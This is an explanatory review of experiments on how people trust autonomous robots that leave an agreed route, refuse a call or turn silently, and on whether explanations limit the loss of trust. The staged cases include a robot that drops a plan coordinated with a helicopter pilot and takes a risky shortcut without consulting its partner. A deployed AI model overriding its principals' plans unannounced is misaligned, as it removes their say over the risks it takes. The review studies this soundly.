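# How people judge and trust autonomous robots that deviate from their instructions and then justify the deviation

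## What counts as a deviation, and what does it mean to trust a robot?

Research on human–robot trust studies when people rely on machines that act without step-by-step control, and whether they are right to. Some of it concerns robots that depart from an instruction or plan and then give a reason. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from older work on trust between people in organisations and on trust in automatic systems such as autopilots. Many of its experiments put volunteers into simulated military or rescue missions with a robot teammate.

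Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) simulated one such mission on a computer screen in *The Journey or the Destination*. A participant and a four-legged robot had to reach a drop zone in time to collect supplies from a helicopter, and the agreed route crossed a river by a bridge. The robot took the bridge in the training run. In the "actual" mission, it turned off before the river came into view and headed for the riverbed, which had since dried up. The robot said nothing to half of the participants, while the other half heard a synthetic voice say, "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up." On-screen text then told participants either that the riverbed was dry and the team had arrived two minutes early, or that quicksand had formed and the team had missed the helicopter, so the mission had failed.

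### One turn, four possible events

A deviation is any action that departs from the route, method or task that the person specified or had reason to expect, whether or not it serves the goal. The turn towards the riverbed is a deviation under either ending. The kind of deviation is harder to identify, because at least four different events would look much the same to somebody walking behind the robot.

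The turn could be an error, where a sensor registers wet mud as dry ground and the robot acts on a false belief. The quicksand ending comes close to this, since the robot announced that the river had dried up when it had not fully done so. The turn could also be a better route to the same goal. In that case, the robot has read the ground correctly, the bridge is now the slower route, and the only problem is that the person's understanding of the mission is out of date.

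The robot may also have been choosing between competing goals. Its assignment was to find the fastest yet safest route, but the fastest crossing might not be the safest. Suppose the robot had put the chance of quicksand at one in ten and gone ahead because the helicopter would not wait. Even if its sensors and calculations were correct, the person might object to the trade-off because they had no say in it. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) compared errors with choices of this kind. After the team runs into a hazard, the robot explains either that it failed to detect the threat or that it put the mission first and took the fastest route despite the risk. They point out that most earlier work on broken trust dealt with errors and technical failures. The few studies of deliberate choices tended to give the robot odd motives, such as selfishness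 or monetary gain, whereas a considered trade-off that harms somebody is easier to imagine in the field.

Finally, suppose the person says "take the bridge" and the robot declines or delays, perhaps because it has detected a crack in the deck. This is a refusal, because the request still stands and the robot has not met it.

These categories overlap, since a refusal can rest on a misreading of the bridge and a better route usually involves some small risk. They are still worth separating because a faulty sensor needs fixing, a robot that finds a better route needs to announce it, and a disputed trade-off raises the question of who sets the priorities. The outcome doesn't show which kind of deviation occurred, because a robot that weighed the odds sensibly may still hit quicksand and one with a broken sensor may get across. Even so, people tend to rate the thinking behind a decision as better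 when the result was good, which psychologists call outcome bias.

### Why delegating by goal produces surprises

How often such turns happen depends on how the person delegates the task. Kox and colleagues describe three levels of delegation. In skill-based delegation, the person orders single actions, such as "go left" or "go right". In rule-based delegation, the person calls up a ready-made procedure, such as a blanket search of an area, and the robot carries it out. In goal-oriented delegation, the person states the goal ("be at the drop zone before the helicopter") and the robot chooses how to reach it. The suitable level depends on the robot's autonomy, which ranges from manual control, through control in which a human can veto the robot's plan, to full autonomy, in which the human is at most told of the plan.

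A robot that turns right on the command "go left" has almost certainly malfunctioned. When a person delegates a goal instead, an unexpected move no longer implies a malfunction. Many routes now fit the instruction, and the person has usually pictured one of them at the briefing, while the robot relies on what its sensors pick up along the way. If conditions change after the briefing, a robot that is working properly will leave the pictured route, and one that stuck to it would be less useful. Kox and colleagues give the example of a drone that changes course to avoid a collision without informing its operator. The operator sees only a departure from the plan and may take manual control, which loses the benefit of delegating.

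The riverbed mission complicates this account because it leaves open whether the robot was entitled to turn. Participants heard that they must strictly follow the plan because the team had coordinated it with the helicopter pilot. The robot was given only a goal, which was to find the fastest and safest way while covering its human partner. Some of the participants' displeasure could therefore have been a fair reaction to a breach of orders rather than a misunderstanding.

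### Trust and perceived trustworthiness

Anyone who delegates by goal gives up supervising each step. Most of this work builds on an account of trust from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. Lee and See (2004) applied these ideas to machines in their review *Trust in automation*, but defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They called it an attitude to separate it from reliance, which is a behaviour. In their scheme, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions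 lead to behaviour. Whether a person relies on a machine therefore depends on trust and on many other factors, such as workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill.

On either definition, following the robot is not the same as trusting it. Participants in the riverbed mission had to stay close to the robot for cover and had no other route, so they would have followed it whatever they thought of it. Mayer and colleagues make the same point about offices, where an employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal.

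Predictability also differs from trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". He is perfectly predictable, but nobody will risk bringing him bad news. A robot that still went to the bridge after the bridge had collapsed would likewise be predictable but unhelpful. Some questionnaires nevertheless treat predictability as part of trust. Malle and Ullman's 16-item scale for robots, as set out in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), includes "predictable" and "consistent" among its reliability items. A robot that leaves the route for a good reason could score lower on those items even though its user wanted that flexibility.

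Trust is a state of the truster, while perceived trustworthiness is the truster's judgement of the other party. Mayer and colleagues divide perceived trustworthiness into three dimensions. *Ability* is the set of skills that gives a party influence in a specific domain, so an excellent navigator may still be bad at judging mud. *Benevolence* is how far the truster believes the other party wants to do them good, aside from any profit motive. *Integrity* is the truster's perception that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable, based partly on whether its actions match its words. The dimensions are related but can vary independently. For example, a well-meaning mentor who lacks the right knowledge can damage a career, and a brilliant, honest mentor may have no particular attachment to the person he advises. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which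 matters most before they know anything about the other party.

At the riverbed, participants may doubt the robot's ability to tell dry ground from quicksand. They may doubt its benevolence if they think it gave their safety too little weight, and its integrity if they think it drops an agreed plan when it likes or without telling them. In the error-or-choice study, Kox and colleagues expect an error to reduce trust mainly in the robot's ability, and a choice that compromises someone's well-being to reduce trust in its benevolence.

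Most of the "trust" measured in the riverbed experiment is, strictly speaking, perceived trustworthiness. Participants rated, for example, whether the robot was competent and effective, would act in their best interest and was honest. Calling this trust is often harmless, but a person can think a robot is competent and honest and still be unwilling to follow it onto a riverbed.

Lee and See use a parallel set of terms for automation. *Performance* is what the automation does, including how reliably it does it. *Process* is how it operates: whether its algorithms suit the situation and whether the operator can understand them. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether its present use falls within their intent. Their table pairs ability with performance, integrity with process and benevolence with purpose. (The error-or-choice paper lists the terms in an order that would swap the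 partners of integrity and benevolence; Lee and See's own pairing is the one to follow.)

The scheme also describes how people reason from one kind of information to another. Someone who watches the robot turn observes its performance and may infer that the navigation, part of its process, is broken. Someone who knows that the planner recomputes the route when the terrain changes could have predicted the turn. Lee and See argue that trust with a single basis can be volatile, and that trust based on understanding the agent's motives is less fragile than trust based only on its record.

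### Can a machine be benevolent?

Many readers will think it a category mistake to call a robot benevolent. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to parties that the truster sees as acting with volition. Lee and See grant that automation lacks intentionality, and that this is most a problem for trust based on purpose, because loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people. They answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people attribute motives to machines anyway, especially those with human characteristics such as speech.

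Kox and colleagues accept that developers program a robot's priorities. They still use human terms for robots because robots are gaining discretion over decisions where priorities matter. One of their examples is a security robot that patrols a parking lot. Even if it does its job well, people may lose trust in it, and in the firms that made and deployed it, because its design puts security ahead of privacy. Measuring only the robot's performance would not capture that objection.

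Another reply is that people do rate robots on these dimensions, and their answers are consistent. In the riverbed study, the eleven questionnaire items had a Cronbach's alpha of between 0.83 and 0.94 across eight measurements. (Alpha measures how closely items rise and fall together; its maximum is 1.) In the error-or-choice study, the ratings of human and robotic partners did not differ. These results are decent evidence that the ratings are more than noise, but weaker evidence that people credit the robot with goodwill. Alpha would also be high if participants formed one overall impression of the robot and answered every item from it, although benevolence ratings held steady at the turn while ability and integrity ratings fell, which is evidence against that explanation.

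In *Can you trust your trust measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) added "not applicable to this robot" and "not applicable to robots in general" to the usual answers on trust questionnaires. People used both options, particularly on questionnaires about the social side of trust. For example, some marked "This robot is principled" as not applicable when the robot was a non-humanoid machine in a fire evacuation. The items they marked as not applicable to robots in general varied with the scenario, so they cannot have had a very firm idea of what a robot is. Yet the average scores did not differ statistically from those of people who weren't given these options.

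The averages are robust, but some respondents would have declined to answer the question if the form had included that option. A robot's benevolence score is probably best read as a measure of how well its behaviour seems to serve the rater's interests, regardless of who set its priorities. *Trust* (Law and Scheutz, 2019), a survey of experiments from 2018 and 2019, uses a coarser division into performance-based and relation-based trust.

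### Why more trust is not always better

Robot designers should aim for calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the robot can be relied on to do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and link it to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept relying on a faulty navigation system until the ship ran aground. Trust that falls short of a system's capabilities, which they call distrust and others call undertrust, leads to disuse, where people reject or needlessly monitor a machine that would have served them well.

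There are four combinations for a deviation. A deviation is "justified" here if what the robot could know when it turned and priorities the person accepts both support it, regardless of how the crossing ended.

| | Trust kept | Trust lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified deviation** | Calibrated: the person goes on relying on a robot that merits it | Undertrust: the person takes over or monitors for no good reason |
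| **Unjustified deviation** | Overtrust: the person follows the robot into the next quicksand | Calibrated: the person checks the robot's judgement before relying on it again |

Measuring only the level of trust after the robot speaks is not enough to distinguish between the two cells in the left column. Kox and colleagues acknowledge the principle when they call a drop in perceived trustworthiness a logical and functional response to errors and reduced reliability.

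The table simplifies, because trust comes in degrees. One mistake by a robot with a long good record should lower trust a little, not eliminate it. Lee and See add two refinements that bear on how far it should fall. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the machine can do barely changes the person's trust. *Specificity* is whether a person trusts particular functions at particular times or the whole machine at all times. After the quicksand, a person with specific trust would doubt the robot's reading of wet ground but still rely on its sense of direction.

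### Transparency, explanation and justification

Kox and colleagues adopt a definition of transparency as the ability of automation to be "inspectable or viewable", so that people can readily know its mechanisms and rationale. In practice, this means how much a person can know about what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. They do not want the robot to be fully transparent, because an operator who had to keep up with everything it did would save no effort by delegating. An explanation is narrower than transparency and states the causes of an action or the reasons for it. A justification is an explanation offered to show that the action was right, or at least permissible.

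The robot's message at the river combines transparency, explanation and justification. "Moving to location: right turn", which followed the announcement about the dry river, makes the robot's movement more transparent but doesn't explain it. The statement that the river had dried up is an explanation. The claim that the new route is faster is a justification because it gives a reason to approve of the route, at least for someone who puts speed first.

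Explaining a deviation is also different from justifying it. "My sensor misread the depth" explains a wrong turn without justifying it. "The bridge was unsafe" would justify the turn if it were true, but it doesn't explain why the robot turned if the planner never considered the bridge's condition. An explanation therefore has to be accurate about how the action came about. A justification has to meet that requirement and also appeal to a standard that the person accepts.

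None of these has to raise trust to be useful. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen, 2017) uses "assurance" for any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. Its running example is an unmanned ground vehicle trying to escape a pursuer on a road network while a human operator advises it. A message that the mission is not proceeding as expected counts as an assurance, and it may well lower the operator's trust just when the operator most needs to step in.

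## How do researchers stage a deviation and measure the reaction?

To learn what a robot's message does to trust, researchers need a robot that leaves the plan at a moment they choose. Field robots rarely do this on schedule, and an operator whose robot has just gone the wrong way has no time for a questionnaire. Most experiments therefore stage the deviation. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, did so with a computer game in which 38 people fought fires alongside a robot teammate. Their game follows the usual sequence:

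1. Teach participants a plan. Players had a short training session on the controls and on what the robot could do. They could put out some fires alone and had to call the robot for others.
2. Let the robot keep to the plan. For the first half of the game it came when players called it.
3. Make it deviate. Halfway through, a player called the robot to a shared fire and it did not come. Without the player's knowledge, it was helping a computer-controlled character out of the building.
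4. Vary what it says. Half the players read "I'm busy." The other half read that the robot couldn't come right now because it had to "help someone evacuate the building first".
5. Reveal the outcome. Here the robot simply came back after 30 seconds and the game went on identically for everyone. The riverbed mission made more of this step, with its two contrasting endings.
6. Measure trust along the way. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points and filled in a longer questionnaire before and after the game.

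### Why the expectation has to come first

In the early, uneventful part of the experiment, players learn to expect the robot to answer calls. Without that expectation, they would have no reason to find its absence odd when it deviates. This part also provides a baseline, so researchers can tell whether a later rating of five out of ten is a drop from nine or no change.

In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft, Guo (2026) had participants build figures out of blocks on the instructions of a human or robot teammate, who alone could see the target. The teammate gave correct instructions in round one and a wrong one in round two, then apologised, explained and promised to be more careful before round three. It admitted the mistake straight away but apologised only after participants had filled in a questionnaire, so Guo could measure the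 loss of trust before the teammate tried to repair it. The wrong instruction was an error rather than a choice, but this timing is useful for studying any kind of deviation. In the firefighting game, the refusal and the message arrived together, so the first rating afterwards mixes their effects.

The training can also exaggerate the surprise. Someone who has only seen the robot obey for ten minutes may mistake its first deviation for a malfunction. An operator told at the briefing that the robot may replan would start with different expectations.

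Researchers also have good reason to measure people's reactions before revealing the outcome. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed two experiments in which a simulated robot advised people whether to put on protective gear before entering a building. The robot followed a fixed script of right and wrong readings, so differences in performance among people working with the same version came only from their own choices. Even so, those who chose correctly more often rated the robot as more benevolent. Each extra correct choice was associated with a rating about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale, in samples of 199 and 159 people. The finding is a correlation, and the results for ability and integrity were less consistent. Still, a rating collected only after a mission has failed probably reflects some of the participant's feelings about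 failing.

### Videos, games and real robots

The easiest way to stage an encounter is a vignette, which describes or shows it to people who take no part. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues presented their fire evacuation as text on a screen, one sentence at a time, with a picture of the robot. For *More Than Trust* (2024), Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues filmed two real robots giving instructions and showed the films to 46 people from a university. They chose video because it was convenient, safe and uniform. Every viewer sees the same robot approach at the same speed, but can only say what they *would* do.

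Participants in a virtual mission take actions themselves and can lose time, points or the mission. The software repeats the deviation exactly and logs every command. People can also play from home. Of the 38 people who played the firefighting mission, 24 took part through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies.

Most laboratories cannot build a physical robot autonomous enough to deviate for a good reason, at the right moment, and then explain why it did so. Researchers therefore use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous.

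| Format | Realism | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or video vignette | Low: people watch and imagine | Very high: everyone gets the same material | Low |
| Virtual mission | Moderate: people act, but at a screen | High: software repeats the deviation | Moderate: building the game takes work, extra players cost little |
| Physical robot, hidden operator | High: the robot is in the room | Moderate: operators follow a script but vary a little | High: staff, space, one session at a time |
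| Physical robot, real autonomy | Highest | Low: the robot may deviate at the wrong moment or not at all | Highest: working autonomy and safety precautions |

Cost has shaped the evidence. Guo's overview of 13 earlier trust experiments describes the robot as physically present in only three. The rest used simulations, videos or online scenarios. (Guo's own acknowledgements thank friends for opening up their networks after a struggle to find 40 participants.)

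### The Bristol rovers

Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, tested 22 people with physical robots over four days in December 2023, in a former department store in Bristol. *Swift trust* is the provisional trust that members of a temporary team place in one another without any shared history. They base it on existing beliefs, for example about the organisation behind a teammate, and on surface cues such as appearance. The team recruited 20 members of the public on the spot, and the other two participants were a police officer and a firefighter. None had more than limited experience of robots.

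Participants imagined being firefighters checking a building for gas leaks after a fire. They walked around a space of about 200 square metres with a tablet, scanning ten codes that stood for gas valves. Five codes indicated a safe valve and earned one point each. The other five indicated damage and earned five points each, but the participant had to call one of two knee-high rovers, red or blue, and wait ten seconds while it inspected the spot. Two hidden experimenters drove the rovers. Before the trial, all participants practised one code of each kind.

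The robot rovers answered every call from half of the participants, but stopped answering the other half from the third minute to the sixth. The tablet showed "Possible communications problem", then "Robot is unavailable" at each call, and finally "Communications restored". Meanwhile, the rovers kept making their rounds in plain view.

*Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues, 2024) reports trust scores from the same experiment, measured by a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100%. After the mission, trust averaged 60.5% in the interrupted group and 81.1% in the uninterrupted group. The interrupted group had started at 73.3%, but its fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.22, meaning that chance alone would produce a change this large about one time in five). The evidence that the interruption mattered therefore comes from the gap between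 the groups, which an experiment without an uninterrupted group would have missed. A rise in trust in the group whose communications worked accounts for part of that gap.

In interviews afterwards, some participants called the robots "rude", and one said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Others thought the robots had something more important to do. One person first assumed a signal fault and began to wonder about the robots' integrity only after three or four unanswered calls. The experimenters therefore couldn't control whether people interpreted the same scripted event as an error or a choice. No participant said they suspected that people were driving the rovers, although asking them directly would have given stronger evidence. The experiment also didn't compare different explanations, so it can't show whether a better message would have helped.

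### What the measures record

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) lists thirty measures of trust from the literature. Four of them matter most for studying staged deviations.

Trusting-beliefs scales measure perceived ability, benevolence and integrity separately. In Gurney and colleagues' version, people rated their agreement with statements such as "The robot is capable of performing its tasks", "The robot is concerned about my welfare" and "I like the robot's values". Such a scale can show whether a deviation made the robot look incompetent or unprincipled. When Gurney and colleagues adapted the scale from the office, they cut the integrity items from six to three, dropping one because it implied that the robot would share its plans. But that item would be among the most informative in a study of unannounced deviations.

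On Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale, which the Bristol team used, participants estimate what percentage of the time the robot will be, for instance, dependable, reliable or unresponsive, and the score is a percentage. The full scale has 40 items and the short one 14. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) notes that Schaefer's paper doesn't define trust and identifies only 11 of the 14 short-scale items. Using the scale on a robot that has stopped responding is also somewhat circular, since a participant who rates it as more "unresponsive" is reporting what the experimenters did. One item can shift a 14-item average by at most about seven points, so this alone cannot explain the 20-point gap in Bristol.

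Both questionnaires are too long to repeat often in mid-mission, though some researchers do repeat them. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) gave Schaefer's 14 items at five points. The usual alternative is a single rating, such as the firefighting game's "How much do you trust your robot companion now?" It takes seconds and catches a dip that a before-and-after questionnaire would miss, but it can't show whether the player doubts the robot's competence or its loyalty. Researchers often write such questions themselves, which makes it hard to compare results between experiments. In the systematic review *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), 26.5% of the articles relied on custom questions.

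Researchers can also measure behaviour by recording whether people follow the robot after a deviation, check its claims against another source, or take over. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes counting how often participants switch the robot from autonomous to manual control, or stop it and do the job themselves. How long people leave the robot unattended is another indicator. Some laboratories add heart rate, skin conductance or eye tracking. However, Kohn and colleagues list heart rate and skin conductance as signs of perceived risk as well as trust, and perceived risk is hard to separate from trust in a simulated fire.

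Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues tried a subtler behavioural measure on the rover data. They calculated how closely a participant's walking speed matched the speed of any robot within two metres. In the interrupted group, people whose movements fell further out of step with the blue robot also reported a greater loss of trust (r = −0.65, p = 0.04). The correlation for the red robot was weaker and not significant, and neither correlation in the other group was significant. The measure needs more testing before it can be used to gauge trust, because only one of the four results fell below the usual threshold, and only just, with about ten people in each group.

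### When the answers and the behaviour disagree

Measures of trust in automation often don't match measures of dependence on it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had recorded both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so someone who trusts a system more than other people do will not necessarily use it more. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that did find a strong relationship between the two, and others where they diverged so much that one team wrote of a "trust reliance paradox".

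In the rover study, the interrupted group reported much less trust, but the number of joint inspections did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants wanted the points and needed a robot to get them, so they waited and called again. The interrupted group also sent about 35 messages per person, compared with about 12 in the other group. Milivojevic and colleagues suggest that more messages may indicate uncertainty about the robots. That is plausible, but participants who kept calling also still wanted the robot to come.

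Following a robot is just as ambiguous, because people may do it for reasons other than trust. In the fire-alarm film that Weerawardhana and colleagues showed, 93% of viewers said they would follow the larger, roughly human-shaped robot and 79% said they would follow a small box on wheels. Many experiments would record this as trust. When the researchers asked why, some viewers mentioned trust, but others mentioned broad shoulders like a policeman's or an automated voice that reminded them of the Underground. Kohn and colleagues point out that perceived risk also matters, since two people with the same opinion of a robot may act differently if one of them sees a safer way out.

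Two questionnaires can also disagree. By the end of the firefighting game, players who had received the explanation gave the robot an average single rating of 7.89, against 6.21 for those who had read "I'm busy." On Schaefer's scale, scores fell by almost the same amount between the start and the end, 5.8 points out of 100 in the explanation group and 6.4 in the other. Webb, Huang and colleagues point out that only the second fall was statistically significant (p = 0.047, against 0.09), but a difference of about half a point between the two falls is no evidence that the explanation protected trust on that scale. The questionnaires probably disagree because they measure different things. Players first filled in Schaefer's scale before they had met the robot, so the change in score compares expectations with experience, and the robot's refusal could lower it whatever reason the robot gave.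 The single rating is closer to how players felt about the robot at that moment.

### What else could produce the result

If an explanation raises the ratings, the reason it gives may not be the cause, because the message may also differ in other ways. The firefighting robot's refusal was two words long in one group and 18 in the other. The longer message was also more polite, implied that the robot would come later, and gave a reason that few people would dispute. Any of these differences could explain higher ratings. In the riverbed mission, half of the participants heard nothing, so the robot's voice gave the others contact as well as information. A fairer comparison would give the other group a message of similar length and courtesy without the reason, for example that the robot can't come right now and has to do something else in the building first. Guo's design has the same problem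 because it combines an apology, an explanation and a promise, so their effects can't be separated.

The questions themselves may make people doubt the robot. Asking players about trust immediately after a refusal implies that the refusal was about trust. Weerawardhana and colleagues raise a related objection to an influential evacuation experiment, which asked people whether their decision to use the robot showed that they trusted it. That wording suggests trust as the reason to people who may have had another. Gurney and colleagues suspect that merely asking whether a robot is benevolent may lead people to think of it in human terms. Comparing two groups given different messages controls for some of this, because both answer the same questions, but the measured size of the drop in trust may still be unreliable. Giving some participants only the final questionnaire would show how much the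 repeated ratings affect the final answers.

The students, passers-by and online workers who take part in these studies are not operators. An operator has training, a history with the machine and a commander to answer to, and may have seen the same robot fail recently. Experience might raise trust by making an odd turn less alarming, or lower it by making a smooth explanation less persuasive. Two emergency professionals among 22 participants are too few to tell which.

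Finally, nobody in these studies was in any danger. Kohn and colleagues call trust without possible negative consequences "effectively meaningless". That is too strong for the games, where players lose points and seem to mind, and some experiments with automated controllers have put performance bonuses at stake. But losing a bonus is much less serious than standing in smoke while the robot goes elsewhere, and the participant who said he or she would be dead was scanning codes in a shop.

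### How much can 20 people per group show?

Many of these studies compare two groups of about 20, such as the 19 and 19 in the firefighting game. A short calculation shows what groups of that size can detect. Write *d* for the true difference between the group averages, in standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average). With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

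n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a difference of half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call medium, the formula gives 63 people per group, and a correction for small samples raises this to 64. With 20 people per group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. If trust ratings on a ten-point scale had a standard deviation of two points, an explanation would have to raise the average by about 1.8 points for the study to detect it reliably. With 11 people per group, as in Bristol, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 1.25 standard deviations.

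An experiment with 20 people per group has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a medium effect (0.5 standard deviations). Two such experiments will often appear to contradict each other by chance alone. With groups this small, a difference must reach about 0.64 standard deviations in the sample to be significant, so every significant result overstates a true effect of 0.5.

Researchers can detect smaller effects without recruiting more people if they adjust for each participant's ratings from before the deviation. When early and late ratings correlate at 0.7, this adjustment roughly halves the number of participants required. The Bristol analysis instead treated the 44 questionnaires from 22 people as if they came from four separate groups, which discarded the information about whose ratings changed. The fall of nearly 13 percentage points may therefore have been real, even though it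 did not reach statistical significance.

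## Does trust fall when a robot leaves the planned route, and does an explanation prevent it?

In two experiments, people rated a robot lower after it left a planned route, but ratings fell less when it gave a reason. The robot gave its reason after the search in one experiment and at the turn in the other. The comparison groups also heard different things, which affects how much of the benefit can be attributed to the explanation.

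### A search robot leaves its path

In *Explanations and trust*, Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023) showed 148 online participants videos of a robot in an urban search-and-rescue scenario. The robot followed the planned path in the first search and left it in the second. It debriefed with its human partner after each search, and the researchers tested four versions of the explanation it gave in the second debriefing. They studied explanations because most research on repairing trust had looked at apologies, which may be out of place when a robot has done something unexpected but not wrong.

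Trust fell after the robot left the planned route, and so did ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity. Explanations limited the fall most when the robot cited something it had noticed in its surroundings as its reason for deviating.

Lyons works at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and some videos made for the laboratory by 2020 suggest what such explanations sound like, though they may not match the four versions in the experiment. According to Stars and Stripes' *Air Force lab wants to find out* (2020), a robot searching an office reports in one video that it "detected a hot coffee cup at the new location", which could mean that somebody was there. In another, it says that it chose the route because "I have your best interest in mind". Both explanations give a reason, but only the first tells the operator something the robot knew that the plan had left out, and the operator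 could check it.

Participants saw the robot keep to the path first and leave it second, so some of the fall in trust could come from watching a second video or answering the same questions again. The comparison between explanations doesn't have this problem. In many other experiments, people may simply have liked a robot that keeps in touch. Here everybody watched a debriefing, so the advantage of one explanation over another probably came from what the robot said. However, if the 148 participants were split evenly over the four versions, each group had 37 members. Comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more, so the study could easily have missed smaller differences between the explanations.

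Participants also shifted responsibility from the human to the robot after the deviation. This makes sense if people hold whoever chose the route responsible for it, since leaving the plan looks like the robot's own decision rather than somebody else's. This responsibility is different from moral blame, because the robot might also get credit if it found a survivor on its new route.

The shift creates a problem for anyone who gives a robot a goal and lets it choose how to reach it. An operator who let the robot leave the path also made a decision, and a commander or a court may hold the operator to it whatever observers think. The finding is about how people see the event and doesn't settle who should answer for it. It is also unclear how the finding relates to the fall in trust. People may trust the robot less because they now see it as the one making decisions, or they may hold it responsible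 because they already doubted it.

### A silent turn and an announced one

Kox and colleagues timed the robot's explanation to the turn in their riverbed mission and tracked people's ratings from there to the end. Their 82 participants were mostly university students, with an average age of 23.6. For half of them, the robot was silent in both the training run and the actual mission. The other half heard short updates throughout, such as "Moving to location: crossing bridge", and the explanation at the turn. The mission then succeeded for half of each group and failed for the other half, which made four groups of 20 or 21 people.

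The software froze the actual mission at four points so that participants could rate the robot's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale.

| When participants rated the robot | Average of all participants | Lead of the talking robot over the silent one | Lead of success over failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | 5.1 | Not significant | Outcome unknown |
| Just after the turn | 4.6 | 1.2 | Outcome unknown |
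| Shortly before the outcome | 4.6 | 1.0 | Outcome unknown |
| After the outcome | 4.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The overall average does not show how ratings changed at the turn. The two robots had nearly equal ratings at the start, so the figures imply that the silent robot's ratings fell by about a point, to around the middle of the scale, while the talking robot's barely changed. Kox and colleagues conclude that the explanation prevented a violation of trust.

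The ratings dropped because the robot turned unexpectedly and said nothing about it. Fatigue or repeated questioning can't explain the drop, since people with the talking robot saw the same turn and filled in the same questionnaires without lowering their ratings. Silence alone can't explain it either. In the training run, where the robot kept to the route, the silent robot's ratings stayed steady and did not differ significantly from the talking robot's.

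Participants noticed the turn. When asked how closely the robot had followed the plan, they rated the training run 6.3 out of 7 on average and the actual mission 3.8. The mission ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Some people evidently thought the robot had abandoned the plan, while others thought it had more or less kept to it, perhaps because they took the plan to be reaching the drop zone rather than crossing the bridge.

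Kox and colleagues report that whether the robot talked had a stronger effect on its perceived ability than on its perceived integrity. It did account for more of the variation in ability ratings, but the difference in points was larger for integrity. Averaged over the mission, the talking robot led the silent one by 1.2 points on integrity and 0.8 on ability. The integrity gap is statistically weaker because people disagreed more about the robot's integrity. Silence therefore seems to damage a robot's reputation for honesty and keeping its word at least as much as its reputation for competence.

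The two experiments disagree on benevolence, which fell along with the other ratings in the search videos but stayed about the same at the riverbed. Kox and colleagues suggest that their mission drew attention to how well the robot carried out its task rather than to what it was for. That may be right, but the results could also differ because a robot that leaves a search path might miss somebody who needs help, while the riverbed robot was still visibly heading for the helicopter.

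### How much did the reason itself contribute?

Explaining the turn was only one difference between the talking robot and the silent one. The talking robot had also been giving updates since the training run, and its message at the river ended with "Moving to location: right turn". Participants would have known from that phrase that the turn was deliberate, even if the robot had not mentioned the river.

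Kox and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's speech might have produced the difference, whatever it said. They answer that the updates affected the ratings only once the robot deviated, which is a good argument against the idea that people just prefer a robot with a voice. Penn State describes a similar pattern in a study of a made-up dating website, in the April 2026 issue of *Computers in Human Behavior*. Whether the site met, exceeded or fell short of people's expectations affected how much they wanted to know about how it worked.

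The argument is weaker against the possibility that speech matters most when something odd happens. An operator who sees a robot turn off the route first wants to know whether it is broken, and a calm "Right turn" would partly answer that. Routine updates added nothing in the training run, but the same updates might still have added something at the turn.

Two more groups would separate the possibilities. One would hear all the updates, including "right turn", but no reason. The other would hear nothing until the turn and then only the reason. If the first group's ratings fell as far as the silent-robot group's, that would show that the reason keeps ratings up. If they hardly fell, a plain status message would be enough, and status messages are much easier to build than explanations.

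The search-robot experiment makes it more likely that the reason helped preserve trust, since the content of the explanation mattered there. But its explanations came after the search and only reduced the fall in trust, whereas Kox and colleagues found no significant fall among people who heard the talking robot. The difference could be due to timing, to the updates, or to the setting, since participants in one study watched a video while those in the other had to walk behind the robot. The evidence that an explanation prevents the loss of trust is currently weaker than the evidence that an informative robot keeps more trust than a silent one.

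### When the stated reason was wrong

In the failed mission, the robot led people into quicksand whether or not it had explained its turn, and the explanation proved wrong. Kox and colleagues expected the failure to do more damage when the robot had turned silently, because they thought people who understood the decision would be more forgiving. One might also expect the opposite, since the robot that explained itself had made a bad claim as well as a bad choice.

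Failure lowered the ratings of the talking and silent robots by about the same amount, and success raised them about equally. The three-way interaction, which tests whether the outcome's effect on ratings depended on whether the robot had talked, was not significant (p = 0.445).

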